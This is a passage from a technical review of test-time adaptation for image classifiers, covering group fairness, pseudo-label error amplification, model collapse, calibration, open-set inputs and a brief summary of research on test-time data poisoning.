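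*SegDebias* (2025) takes a different approach with CLIP, separating the part of the image that shows the attribute of interest and suppressing misleading regions elsewhere. It needs no prior knowledge of the test data, but it works only when the misleading feature occupies its own part of the image. Extending it to abstract attributes remains future work.

### Using the link instead of removing it

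Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, take the opposite approach to TACT. They argue that the link between group and label can help classify ambiguous inputs, provided the model uses the current link rather than the one in its training data. Their method, TTLSA (test-time label-shift adaptation), applies the class-prior correction of Saerens and colleagues to combinations of class and group.

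Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and then uses it in a population where the link between the condition and sex has reversed.

| Share of patients (%) | Training | New population |
|---|---|---|
| Men with effusion | 40 | 10 |
| Women with effusion | 10 | 40 |
| Men without effusion | 10 | 40 |
| Women without effusion | 40 | 10 |

In both populations, half of the patients have an effusion, so ordinary class-prior correction would change nothing. TTLSA multiplies the probability of each class–group pair by the pair's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the model gives an X-ray an 80% chance of showing a man with an effusion and a 20% chance of showing a man without one, TTLSA multiplies 0.8 by 10/40 to get 0.2, and 0.2 by 40/10 to get 0.8. The chance of an effusion therefore falls from 80% to 20%.

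TTLSA needs a model that predicts both class and group, so the model's developers need group labels for the training data. The operator doesn't need them after deployment, because the EM algorithm estimates the new share of each class-group pair from unlabelled inputs. TTLSA then sums over the groups to get the probability of each class. Like ordinary class-prior correction, it changes only the last layer's biases.

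TTLSA needs well-calibrated probabilities, so it first fits a temperature and a bias for each pair of label and group on labelled validation data. It also requires the examples in each pair to look the same as they did in training. It can therefore respond to a change in the mix of groups or in the link between group and label, but not to a change in appearance, such as new hairstyles.

Sun and colleagues tested TTLSA on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, with a linear classifier on frozen representations. They trained the classifier on data in which sex and effusion were strongly linked, then varied the link across 21 test populations. The unadapted model got steadily worse as the link moved away from its training value. Models trained to ignore the link performed about equally well in every population. TTLSA matched those models when sex and effusion were unrelated, since sex then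 carries no information about effusion. It outperformed them when the two were linked in either direction.

These scores are for all patients together, not for men and women separately, so they don't test Sun and colleagues' claim that such adjustments can benefit every group. Their worst-group figures don't test it either, because the test-time correction was switched off. On a version of CivilComments with coarser groups, training the model as if all pairs were equally common gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.27%, up from 68.16% with ordinary training. With the correction on, average accuracy was 85.03%, below the 88.00% of ordinary training.

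Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that some settings restrict or forbid the use of such features. In the example, a man and a woman with equally ambiguous X-rays would get different answers because of their sex. A doctor may consider it sound to use sex this way, but doing so would be unacceptable in hiring.

### When leaving the classifier alone keeps it fair

Asiaee and Aryan prove that some fairness properties still hold when the link between group and label changes, as long as the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of the sick people in a group and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. If the disease becomes more common in that group, but neither the sick nor the healthy members look any different from before, both rates stay the same. So if the rates were equal across groups, a property called equalised odds, they remain equal.

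Other measures do change. If the disease rises from 20% to 40% of the group, the classifier flags 38% of the group instead of 24%, and a flagged person's chance of being ill rises from 67% to 84%. If the other groups haven't changed, the classifier no longer flags every group equally often (demographic parity), and flagged people no longer have the same chance of being ill in every group.

Last-layer adaptation moves the decision boundary, so it can break equalised odds (equal error rates across groups) that the frozen classifier would have kept. For example, Asiaee and Aryan's method uses unlabelled data to estimate how common the label is in each group, corrects the probabilities, and then sets a separate threshold for each group so that it flags all groups equally often. On artificial data, this cut the gap in flagging rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0, but the gap in error rates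 grew from 2.9 points to about 15, and accuracy fell by about 2%. Adjusting the thresholds alone cut the flagging gap to 2.3 points, so correcting the probabilities contributed little.

Unlike T3A, STAD and TACT, this method requires knowing each person's group after deployment. An operator must also decide which kind of equality matters before adapting.

### Few studies measure groups before and after

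Few studies report results by demographic group before and after test-time adaptation. The closest example in face analysis is a 2023 workshop paper by Honarmand, Mutlu and colleagues, *Temporal Consistency based Test Time Adaptation*. Their method updates some of a model's parameters so that its predictions agree from one video frame to the next. In tests of gender prediction on face videos, they report significantly smaller disparities across skin tones, ages and lighting conditions. This is encouraging, but a disparity can also shrink because accuracy falls for the group the model served best.

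*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, and Fair Context Learning, by Yun and colleagues, are about balance between classes, although their titles suggest evidence about subgroups. The first uses "prediction bias" to mean a tendency to predict certain classes too often.

Most of the medical evidence comes from methods that use labels or a separate training stage. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of classifier on top of the same frozen X-ray network. The most accurate one didn't consistently narrow the gaps between groups. The network's early layers carried the least information about race but produced the largest gaps. Removing group information from a representation, as TACT tries to do, may therefore not be enough to make a medical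 classifier treat groups equally.

The gaps can also come from the classifier's decision threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 133 linear classifiers on frozen medical features and traced the differences to the single threshold that all patients share. Class-prior correction and NEO move this kind of threshold for everyone at once.

Two studies of patient records show that learning from a new population can help some groups but not all. In *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* (2026), a model moved to Virginia without learning from Virginia data had error rates that differed by up to 90 percentage points between racial and ethnic groups. For several models that did learn from Virginia data, the largest difference was 13 to 16 points. *Domain adaptive uplift modeling across heterogeneous mental health cohorts*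 (2026) found no consistent reduction in gaps by gender or education, although those gaps were small to begin with.

The Medicaid study's estimates for small groups are also imprecise. Its test set included 53 Native American members. The unadapted model caught 87% of the true cases among them but also flagged 92% of the non-cases, while a model trained only on Virginia data caught 20% of the true cases. These percentages are consistent with a group containing only 15 true cases, where one changed prediction would move the detection rate by almost 7 points. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) partly addresses this problem by combining a few labels with many unlabelled records. On hospital data, this cut the error in performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labels alone.

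### If the operator has some labels

An operator with labelled examples but no list of vulnerable groups can correct the last layer before deployment. MARLA, the method in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to examples where the model assigns a low probability to the true label. It finds the main directions in which the representations of the weighted examples vary, then learns a correction to the class scores that uses only those directions. The correction therefore has far fewer parameters to fit than a new last layer.

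On MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points from 72.1%, without using group labels to train or choose settings. On records of patients with acute heart disease, the gain was 0.9 points from 93.3%.

Gourabathina and colleagues also explain why an incomplete list of groups is risky. They prove that there is always at least one group whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training already does as well for the worst of the remaining groups, or some model that is best for those groups does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) likewise found that the success of several correction methods depended heavily on how the researchers grouped people.

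## How does adaptation make a classifier worse?

When pseudo-labels are wrong, a last-layer method moves the class weight vectors towards the mislabelled examples, and the classifier then repeats the mistake by a wider margin. Adaptation can also make the classifier's stated confidence less accurate without changing any predictions. T3A had both problems in a large benchmark on images of human tissue.

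### Ten degrees between help and harm

In this example, representations are again of length one in the plane, with prototypes at 0° for class A and 90° for class B, so the boundary is at 45°. After a shift, the examples form three groups of equal size. All of class A is at 10°, half of class B is at 80°, and the other half of class B is at 40°, which the classifier misclassifies as A.

The update moves each prototype to the average direction of the examples assigned its label. A's prototype moves to 25°, between A's own examples and the misread half of B's, and B's prototype moves to 80°. The boundary moves to 52.5°, which leaves the misread examples 12.5° on the wrong side, up from 5°. Their score for A now exceeds their score for B by 0.20, up from 0.12. Every example keeps its label, so further updates don't move the prototypes or correct the errors.

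If the second half of B is at 50° instead, the same rule helps. The classifier labels all of B correctly, the prototypes move to 10° and 65°, and the boundary moves to 37.5°. The examples at 50° were 5° on the right side of the boundary and are now 12.5° from it. Averaging widened the margin of the existing predictions in both cases, but only in the second were those predictions all correct. The method can't check whether they are correct, because the unlabelled data would have looked the same if the group at 40° had belonged to A, and the first update would then have been right.

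The first error can also lead to more errors. Suppose class B has a few more examples at 50°, too few to affect the averages. The source model labels them correctly, but once the boundary reaches 52.5°, the adapted classifier mislabels them too. T3A, whose pseudo-labels come from the source model, would still add these examples to B's support set. In STAD, the new mistakes would pull A's weight further towards B.

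T3A's entropy filter would also help here. The entries at 40° are close to the source model's boundary and have high entropy, so a strict filter removes them from A's support set. With many entries, the prototypes end up near 10° and 80° and the boundary returns to 45°. This prevents the harm, but half of class B is still on the wrong side of the boundary.

### Errors that all point the same way

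Mistakes scattered evenly between two classes pull both prototypes and partly cancel out, but mistakes caused by a shift tend to go in one direction. *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives a theoretical result for two classes that form Gaussian clusters and shift by the same amount. The number of wrong pseudo-labels depends on how far the shift moves examples in the direction that separates the classes. In part of the space, the share of wrong pseudo-labels can approach 100%, as it does for the group at 40°.

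This is a problem for training losses designed to tolerate wrong labels, which generally assume that most labels around any given input are correct. However, the result assumes a very regular shift. It is also based on every incoming example, so a method that picks its pseudo-labels selectively could do better.

### Small steps are easier to follow

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analyses gradual self-training, which uses the current classifier to label each new set of inputs and then fits a new classifier to those labels. If the data move a little at a time, this procedure can refit the classifier before many examples cross the boundary.

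Their main theorem covers linear classifiers with two classes. It requires that some linear classifier separates the classes well at every step, although it can be a different one each time, and that the share of each class stays the same. The examples must also move slowly. If R is the greatest length allowed for the weight vector, training tries to keep examples at least 1/R from the boundary, and no example may move that far in one step. Let ρ be the furthest that any example moves. The classifier's loss after one step is then at most

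2 / (1 − ρR) × (loss before the step),

plus the loss of the best possible classifier and a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. The loss in this formula is never smaller than the error rate.

If the examples move by half the permitted distance, so that ρR = 0.5, the multiplier is 4. With unlimited data and perfectly separable classes, a loss of 1% could become 4%, then 16%, then 64%. A classifier that starts with zero loss stays at zero, however many steps follow.

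The theorem gives only an upper limit, but the loss can grow rapidly. Kumar and colleagues construct a stream on which the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%. They also show that self-training can double the loss on data that haven't changed, even though the loss would have stayed the same if the classifier had been left alone.

The result is much better under stricter assumptions. Suppose each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, unlabelled data are unlimited, and the first classifier is nearly the best possible. If each step moves the class centres by no more than an eighth of the smallest distance between them, and each update keeps the new weights close to the old ones, the procedure finds the best classifier every time. The limit on movement rules out the undetectable swap described earlier, in which two classes trade places.

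Kumar and colleagues tested the procedure on the yearbook portraits, with an earlier split than in *Wild-Time*. They trained on the first 2,000 portraits (1905–1935), adapted through the next 14,000, and tested on 2,000 from 1969–1973. They also tested it on handwritten digits that gradually rotate by up to 60°.

| Accuracy on the final data (%) | Yearbook portraits | Rotating digits |
|---|---|---|
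| Source model | 75.3 | 31.9 |
| Self-training on the final data only | 76.9 | 33.0 |
| Self-training on all the unlabelled data together | 78.9 | 38.0 |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8 | 87.9 |

The second and third methods did not use the order of the data, and they gained much less. But a population can change gradually even when each example changes suddenly. In another test, Kumar and colleagues gradually replaced all the upright digits with ones already rotated by 55° to 60°. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5%, compared with 33.0% for self-training on the final data alone. The same kind of change happens when a hospital replaces its scanners one at a time, or when a service's new users look different from its old ones.

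### What carries over to a frozen feature extractor?

The theorem concerns a linear classifier on fixed inputs, so it also applies to a last layer on frozen representations that meet its conditions. In particular, some last layer must still separate the classes after each step. If a shift makes the classes overlap in representation space, adapting in smaller steps won't separate them again.

The guarantee applies to a classifier fitted by minimising a particular loss, so it doesn't extend to T3A or STAD, which both use averages. A class-sorted stream also breaks the guarantee's condition that class shares stay constant. Kumar and colleagues retrained the whole network at each step, so the gain on the portraits didn't come from adapting the last layer alone.

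Still, the theory suggests that T3A loses the benefit of small steps by taking its pseudo-labels from the source model. In the earlier example, where the data turn by 120° in total, the source model ends up labelling all of class A as B. T3A would put those examples in B's support set however slowly the data turned, whereas STAD could follow a slow turn.

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) improves the analysis of the same procedure. According to Niu and colleagues, later work made the error bound depend less on the number of steps by measuring the total shift instead. They conclude that existing theory offers no universal guarantee for test-time adaptation.

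Theory doesn't settle whether pseudo-labels should be all-or-nothing, as in T3A, or shared between classes, as in STAD. Kumar and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on shared labels may never change if those labels are its own probabilities. In their experiments on the portraits, all-or-nothing labels gave 82.6% accuracy and shared ones 80.1%. Niu and colleagues cite an analysis of two Gaussian classes in which all-or-nothing labels can fail, while another kind of pseudo-label produces a classifier close to the best possible. Neither theoretical result covers a method that averages representations.

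### Collapse after many visits

An adaptation method can perform well in a short test and fail later. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, ran adaptation methods through the same sequence of image corruptions 20 times, much as a security camera might record the same changes of light every day. The streams contained runs of similar classes.

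| Error rate (%) | CIFAR-10-C, first visit | CIFAR-10-C, 20th visit | ImageNet-C, first visit | ImageNet-C, 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| LAME | 31.1 | 31.1 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 99.9 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.2 |

RoTTA and TRIBE are methods for streams whose conditions keep changing, and PeTTA is Hoang and colleagues' own method. On ImageNet-C, RoTTA improved until its third visit and still beat the source model on its sixth, but by the eighth its error rate was 95.1%. LAME's error rate stayed the same throughout because LAME carries nothing over between batches.

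To explain the decline, Hoang and colleagues studied a very simple classifier. Each input is a single number, and each of the two classes, 0 and 1, has a prototype. The classifier labels a batch with its current prototypes, then moves each prototype part of the way towards the average of the inputs with its label. Let D be the distance between the true class centres and d the distance from class 0's prototype to class 1's true centre. Let ε be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. In their analysis, class 0's prototype keeps moving towards class 1 as long as

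ε > 1 − d/D.

At the start, d equals D, so any contamination moves the prototype. If the true centres are at 0 and 2 and ε stays at 10%, the prototype stops at 0.2, where d/D is 0.9. Constant contamination therefore shifts the prototype by a fixed amount. The model collapses only if ε keeps rising as the prototype moves, until class 0's prototype reaches the overall average and the classifier labels every input 0.

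The simulation supports this account, but only when errors are added deliberately. Hoang and colleagues drew 6,000 inputs from two overlapping classes and changed 10% of the correct pseudo-labels for class 1 to 0 at every step. This steady supply of mistakes in one direction made the classifier collapse. Without it, the classifier made mistakes in both directions but stayed stable, even though the classes overlapped so much that the best possible classifier would get 16% of inputs wrong.

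The analysis also shows that classes with nearby centres are more likely to merge. Something similar happened to RoTTA on CIFAR-10-C, where the collapsed model labelled almost every animal as a deer and most vehicles as aeroplanes. An operator could therefore use the source model's representations to find the pairs of classes most likely to merge.

In this analysis the inputs are fixed and only the prototypes move, so it fits a last-layer method such as STAD better than it fits the methods in the table. It doesn't describe T3A, whose pseudo-labels don't depend on its prototypes. Hoang and colleagues didn't test any method that adapts only the last layer, so how STAD would behave after 20 visits is still unknown.

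PeTTA itself works the other way round. It keeps the last layer fixed and trains the feature extractor, slowing down when the model seems to be going astray. For each class, it compares the running average of the representations, μ̂, with the average on the training data, μ_0:

γ = 1 − exp(−(μ̂ − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ_0)),

where Σ_0 describes the spread of the class in training. If the average γ is 0.75, PeTTA cuts its update rate to a quarter of the starting value and applies 75% of its maximum penalty for moving away from the source model. It also penalises predictions that differ from the source model's.

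This brake would work poorly with a frozen feature extractor. Hoang and colleagues treat a large γ as a sign of trouble because they assume that adaptation brings new representations back to where the training data were. When the extractor is frozen, the representations of a shifted class stay shifted. A large γ could then mean only that hairstyles have changed, and the brake would stop the method from adapting to the change it is meant to follow.

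### Longer weights, higher confidence

Multiplying every class weight vector by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the predictions, because the highest score remains the highest. For example, if an input is at 30° and the weight vectors for classes A and B are at 0° and 90°, all of length one, the scores are 0.87 and 0.50, and softmax gives class A a probability of 59%. If both weight vectors have length 10 instead, the scores are 8.7 and 5.0, and the probability rises to 97%.

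A model that trains on its own pseudo-labels can easily become overconfident. It already agrees with every label, so it can lower its loss just by scaling up its weights. Kumar and colleagues prove that, unless the size of the weights is limited, self-training can reach the lowest possible loss this way without changing any prediction. In their yearbook experiment, self-training reached 82.6% accuracy with safeguards against overfitting and 76.5% without them.

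T3A doesn't minimise a loss, but it can still change the model's confidence because it discards the lengths of the source weights. If those weights had length 10, T3A could reduce a confidence of 97% to 59% without moving the boundary. If they were shorter than 1, it could raise the confidence instead. Iwasawa and Matsuo found that T3A lowered average prediction entropy on new kinds of image, meaning the model became more confident. They attribute this to a boundary that avoids dense groups of examples, but entropy also falls when all the scores are scaled up, so lower entropy alone doesn't show that the boundary has improved.

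LAME raises confidence in a different way, because it adds up the neighbours' probabilities almost as if they were independent evidence. But they come from the same model, which tends to make the same mistakes on similar inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### How calibration error works

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it states a confidence of 80%. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

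ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. In one bin, 60 predictions have an average confidence of 95%, but 51 are right, so accuracy is 85% and the gap is 10 points. In the other bin, 40 predictions have an average confidence of 65%, and 28 are right, so accuracy is 70% and the gap is 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

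Over all 100 predictions, average confidence is 83% and accuracy is 79%, a difference of only 4 points. The difference is small because underconfidence in the second bin partly offsets overconfidence in the first. ECE counts both errors but doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, which need opposite corrections. An operator without labels can at least compare average confidence on the same inputs before and after adaptation. A large change in confidence with few changed predictions suggests that the scale of the scores has changed.

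### T3A and LAME on tissue images

Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, tested 17 methods, including an unadapted model as a baseline, on two collections of tissue images with five networks. For the first, they trained models to recognise tumours and adapted them separately to each of the five hospitals in Camelyon17. For the second, they trained models to distinguish nine types of colorectal tissue and adapted them to images from a different group of patients. Repeating each combination with several random seeds gave 2,958 runs, or 174 per method.

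They measured discrimination with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tumour image gets a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They also compared explanation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the model's output. In the table, an explanation stability of 1 means the maps didn't change.

| Method | What it changes | Change in AUC | Change in ECE | Explanation stability |
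|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | class weight vectors | −0.134 | +0.199 | 1.000 |
| LAME | predictions | 0.000 | +0.027 | 1.000 |
| ROID | feature extractor | −0.039 | +0.020 | 0.924 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | feature extractor | −0.016 | +0.010 | 0.786 |
| Tent | feature extractor | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.849 |
| CoTTA | feature extractor | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

T3A did far more damage than any other method. It lowered AUC by 0.134, enough to take a model from 0.95 to about 0.82, and raised ECE by almost 20 percentage points. Different score lengths can't explain the fall in AUC. In a two-class task, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number or adding a constant to one class's scores leaves the ranking of the images, and therefore AUC, unchanged. So T3A must have changed the direction along which the last layer separates tumour from normal tissue.

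Bahumanya and colleagues also counted what they call silent failures, runs in which AUC changed by less than 0.02 while ECE rose by more than 0.05. LAME produced 31 of the 54 silent failures (18% of its runs) and T3A produced 20 (11% of its runs). A hospital that checked only AUC would have missed all 54. Bahumanya and colleagues describe accuracy in these runs as stable, but AUC can't establish that, because accuracy can fall sharply while AUC stays the same if adaptation moves the threshold between two classes.

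The explanation maps did not reveal the problem either. They stayed perfectly stable (1.000), which Bahumanya and colleagues attribute to the frozen feature extractor. That makes sense for LAME, which changes only the final probabilities, but it is odd for T3A. T3A replaces the classes' weight vectors, and a map of what affects a class's score depends on that class's weight vector as well as on the extractor. The perfect stability therefore suggests that the maps explained the source model's scores rather than T3A's. Maps shown to doctors should come from the classifier that made the prediction.

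### Was it a fair test of T3A?

Bahumanya and colleagues used each method's recommended default settings, which is realistic because an operator without labels can't tune a method on the new data. But T3A has no obvious default for M, the number of entries it keeps per class, because Iwasawa and Matsuo chose M using images from the training domains. Bahumanya and colleagues don't report the value they used, and the choice can matter a great deal, as it did on the pixelated photographs described earlier. Their benchmark therefore shows what can happen when an operator uses T3A without tuning it, but not how well a tuned version would do.

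Liu and colleagues got the opposite result on Camelyon17, where T3A raised accuracy from 62.3% to 70.0%. They used test labels to choose T3A's settings, started from a different source model and measured accuracy instead of AUC. A model that is right only 62% of the time on a two-class task may have a badly placed threshold, and T3A could correct the threshold even while making the ranking worse. The two results are compatible, but they make it hard to predict what T3A would do at a new hospital. Even with settings chosen on the test data, T3A lost 2.2 points on the satellite images from later years.

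The feature-extractor methods may also be less safe than they look in the table, because some methods probably did no harm only because they changed very little. On the three transformer networks, the methods could adjust only the final normalisation layers and the last layer, and the explanation maps barely changed. No method raised AUC by more than 0.001, so there was almost nothing to gain from adapting on these images.

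### SICL: does the prediction survive a change of style?

The usual remedy for poor calibration, a single temperature chosen on labelled data, works badly when the stream or the model keeps changing. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed model on 15 types of corruption. Its calibration error was about 20% for both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the pattern of over- and underconfidence was quite different. When they adapted a model with Tent on a single type of noise, its calibration error tripled from the start to the end of the stream.

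Their method, SICL (style invariance as a correctness likelihood), estimates confidence separately for each input. It assumes that a correct prediction depends on an image's content and should survive a change in its style:

1. In the network's first layer, SICL computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel, which reflect such things as colour and texture.
2. It adds random noise to these values to make 20 variants of the image's internal representation, passes them through the rest of the network, and counts how many keep the original prediction.
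3. It makes a second set of variants with damaged content. A model that still gives the same answer for these is probably not looking at the content, so SICL lowers its confidence.

The final confidence is

(share of style variants that agree) × (1 − share of damaged variants that agree).

If 19 of 20 style variants keep the prediction and 18 of 20 damaged ones change it, the confidence is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. This calculation doesn't change the predicted class for the original input.

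Nam and colleagues combined SICL with five feature-extractor methods, including Tent and SAR. They compared SICL with several other ways of estimating confidence, including MC dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions, and PseudoCal, which fits a temperature to artificial mixtures of the test images. Each test on a steady stream used one corruption, while the corruptions in the changing streams came in irregular runs.

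| Average ECE (%) | One temperature | MC dropout | PseudoCal | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, steady | 21.9 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, changing | 18.3 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C, steady | 13.8 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C, changing | 44.4 | 12.4 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet-C, steady | 17.4 | 16.7 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet-C, changing | 15.4 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 8.4 |

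SICL has the lowest error in every row. Nam and colleagues report an average advantage of 13 points, but that average includes a weak competitor, TransCal, whose error reached 48%. Compared with the best alternative in each row, SICL's advantage averages just under 6 points. The full results probably also contain a copying error, because PseudoCal and SICL have identical figures for the vision transformer on the steady streams of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

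Nam and colleagues' method of computing ECE probably inflates all of these numbers. Their formula calculates ECE within each batch and then averages over batches, so many bins contain only a handful of predictions. If a perfectly calibrated model makes four predictions at 80% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 80% by an average of 16 points through chance alone. The comparison between methods may still hold, but the figures aren't comparable with an ECE computed over a whole dataset.

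SICL could work poorly with two classes, as in the yearbook task or tumour detection. A damaged image would often keep its predicted class by chance, perhaps half the time, and the formula would then cap the model's confidence at about 50%. Nam and colleagues tested SICL on tasks with at least ten classes. Their appendix mentions a sensitivity setting that is missing from the formula, so the code may behave differently from the formula. In Bahumanya and colleagues' benchmark, which included two-class tumour detection, SICL on its own changed ECE by only −0.001.

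None of these studies combined SICL with T3A, which seems to need it most. Combining them would lose much of what makes last-layer methods attractive. With 20 variants of each kind, SICL needs about 40 extra passes through almost the whole network for each image, although Nam and colleagues found that five variants were enough to bring ECE below 10%. It also needs access to the first layer, so a customer who receives only embeddings can't use it. And it would probably miss the kind of error described at the start of this section. If a new hairstyle puts a group of portraits firmly on the wrong side of the boundary, changing their brightness or texture won't move them back across it, and SICL will assign high confidence to the wrong answer.

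## What can unfamiliar or hostile inputs do to the weights?

A last-layer method assigns every input to one of the classifier's existing classes, so a wildlife camera's classifier will label a drone or a hiker as some kind of animal. If the classifier is confident, the method then averages the picture into that animal's prototype, which can cause errors on pictures of real animals. Several studies have shown that deliberately misleading inputs can badly damage methods that adapt the feature extractor, but they didn't test last-layer methods.

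### How five unknown inputs move a prototype

Suppose the templates for classes A and B again point to 0° and 90°, and almost all members of each class lie exactly on their template. Five inputs from an unknown class arrive at −60°. Each scores 0.50 for A and −0.87 for B, a gap of 1.37, while a typical member of A scores 1 and 0, a gap of 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the classifier is more confident about the unknown inputs than about typical members of A. An input can fit A poorly and still get a confident label if it fits B much worse.

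All five therefore pass T3A's entropy filter and stay in A's support set. Their effect depends on how many entries the set can hold.

| Entries kept for A | Unknown inputs among them | Direction of A's prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −60° |
| 20 | 5 | −14° |
| 100 | 5 | −3° |

With a five-entry memory, T3A misclassifies an unusual member of A at 30°, scoring it 0 for A and 0.50 for B. The source model scored it 0.87 for A. A larger memory dilutes the five unknown inputs, but only until more of them arrive. Predictions for typical members of A are never confident enough for those members to replace the unknown inputs. Once 100 unknown inputs have arrived, they fill even the largest memory in the table.

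STAD gives old examples less and less influence, so it can recover from a brief burst of unknown inputs. A weight that adapts more slowly turns less during the burst but takes longer to recover. Suppose the five unknown inputs are the only ones assigned to A in a batch, and ignore smoothing and the shrinkage of uncertain weights. A's weight turns by 51° if the old weight counts as one example, and by 19° if it counts as ten. After the next batch brings 20 real members of A, the weight is within about 2° of its starting point in the first case and within 6° in the second.

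### UAPA: deciding what is unknown

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, present UAPA, a method for streams that mix known and unknown classes. It judges each input by two measures:

1. **Distance from the known classes.** This is 1 minus the highest cosine between the input's representation and any class weight vector. UAPA computes it with a frozen copy of the source model.
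2. **Lack of evidence.** UAPA converts each class score s into a positive number, log(1 + e^s) + 1, and divides the number of classes by the sum of these numbers. The result is high when every score is low, even if one class is clearly ahead. UAPA then rescales the results so that they run from 0 to 1 within each batch.

UAPA takes a weighted average of the two measures and treats the input as known if the average is below a threshold. In the example, an unknown input has a distance of 0.5 and an evidence measure of 0.60, while a typical member of A has a distance of 0 and an evidence measure of 0.50. If the batch contains only these two kinds of input, the evidence measures become 1 and 0 after rescaling. With equal weighting, the averages are then 0.75 and 0, so UAPA can separate inputs that an entropy filter would confuse.

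Because of the rescaling, one input gets a value of about 1 even in a batch with no unknown inputs, and the value is always 0 in a batch of one. A more basic problem is that UAPA can mistake a known class that has moved for unknown inputs. If class A had shifted to −60°, its members would get exactly the same values as the unknown inputs, and UAPA would reject the examples most useful for adapting to the shift.

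UAPA also keeps a prototype for each class. It stores the representations of accepted inputs by pseudo-label and updates the prototypes after every ten batches that contain at least one accepted input, then empties the store. Each new prototype is 90% the old one and 10% the direction of the class's stored average, rescaled to length one. A class with no stored inputs keeps its old prototype. Even if every input stored for A were unknown and lay at −60°, a prototype at 0° would turn by only about 5° per update.

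UAPA keeps the class weight vectors fixed and uses these prototypes as targets while it trains the normalisation layers. Training pulls accepted inputs towards their prototypes and makes their predictions more confident, and does the reverse for rejected inputs.

Hu and colleagues tested UAPA on streams in which half the inputs were unknown. The known inputs were corrupted CIFAR photographs, and the unknown ones were pictures of house numbers with the same corruptions. The table gives each method's accuracy on the known inputs and the share of unknown inputs it would accept if its threshold were set to accept 95% of the known ones.

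| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | Unknown accepted (%) | CIFAR-100-C accuracy (%) | Unknown accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7 | 79.5 | 53.3 | 95.0 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | 84.2 | 76.9 | 57.2 | 84.3 |
| Tent | 79.1 | 95.8 | 50.2 | 93.5 |
| UniEnt | 84.3 | 37.3 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| UAPA | 84.5 | 13.6 | 60.1 | 27.6 |

Tent did worse than the unadapted model on both datasets. UAPA avoided that loss, but its accuracy was only 0.2 and 1.1 points above that of UniEnt, an earlier method for mixed streams. Its main advantage was recognising unknown inputs. Updating the prototypes also helped mainly with this. Without the updates, average accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but the share of unknown inputs accepted rose from 20.6% to 39.9%.

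House numbers look very different from animals and vehicles. When Hu and colleagues instead treated a fifth of the CIFAR classes as unknown, UAPA accepted 88% of the unknown inputs. A wildlife camera is more likely to face this harder case, such as an antelope species it wasn't trained on. All the results come from a single random seed.

T3A or STAD could use UAPA's distance measure to screen inputs, since the measure needs only the source model's representations and class weight vectors. The experiments don't cover that combination.

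### When someone submits inputs to cause errors

When users share a classifier that adapts its weights to their inputs, one person's inputs can change the predictions for everyone else. This is called test-time data poisoning. The attacker needs no access to the training data, and the other users' inputs can be ordinary. In a fixed classifier that handles each input separately, a misleading input affects only its own prediction.

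In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) assumed that the attacker knew the model's current parameters and all the other inputs in the batch. They tested recomputed batch statistics, Tent and four methods that train on pseudo-labels, with batches of 200 images. On ImageNet-C, ten hostile images made the model give one chosen image a chosen wrong label in 93% to 99% of attempts, depending on the method. In attacks meant to lower accuracy in general, 20 hostile images raised Tent's error rate on the rest of the batch from 45% to 75%.

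The attack worked through the recomputed batch statistics, so the attacker didn't need to know which method the operator had chosen. T3A, STAD and NEO don't recompute those statistics. Wu and colleagues say a method that uses neither batch statistics nor self-training would need a different attack. T3A and STAD still learn from the model's own predictions, so avoiding batch statistics doesn't show that they are safe.

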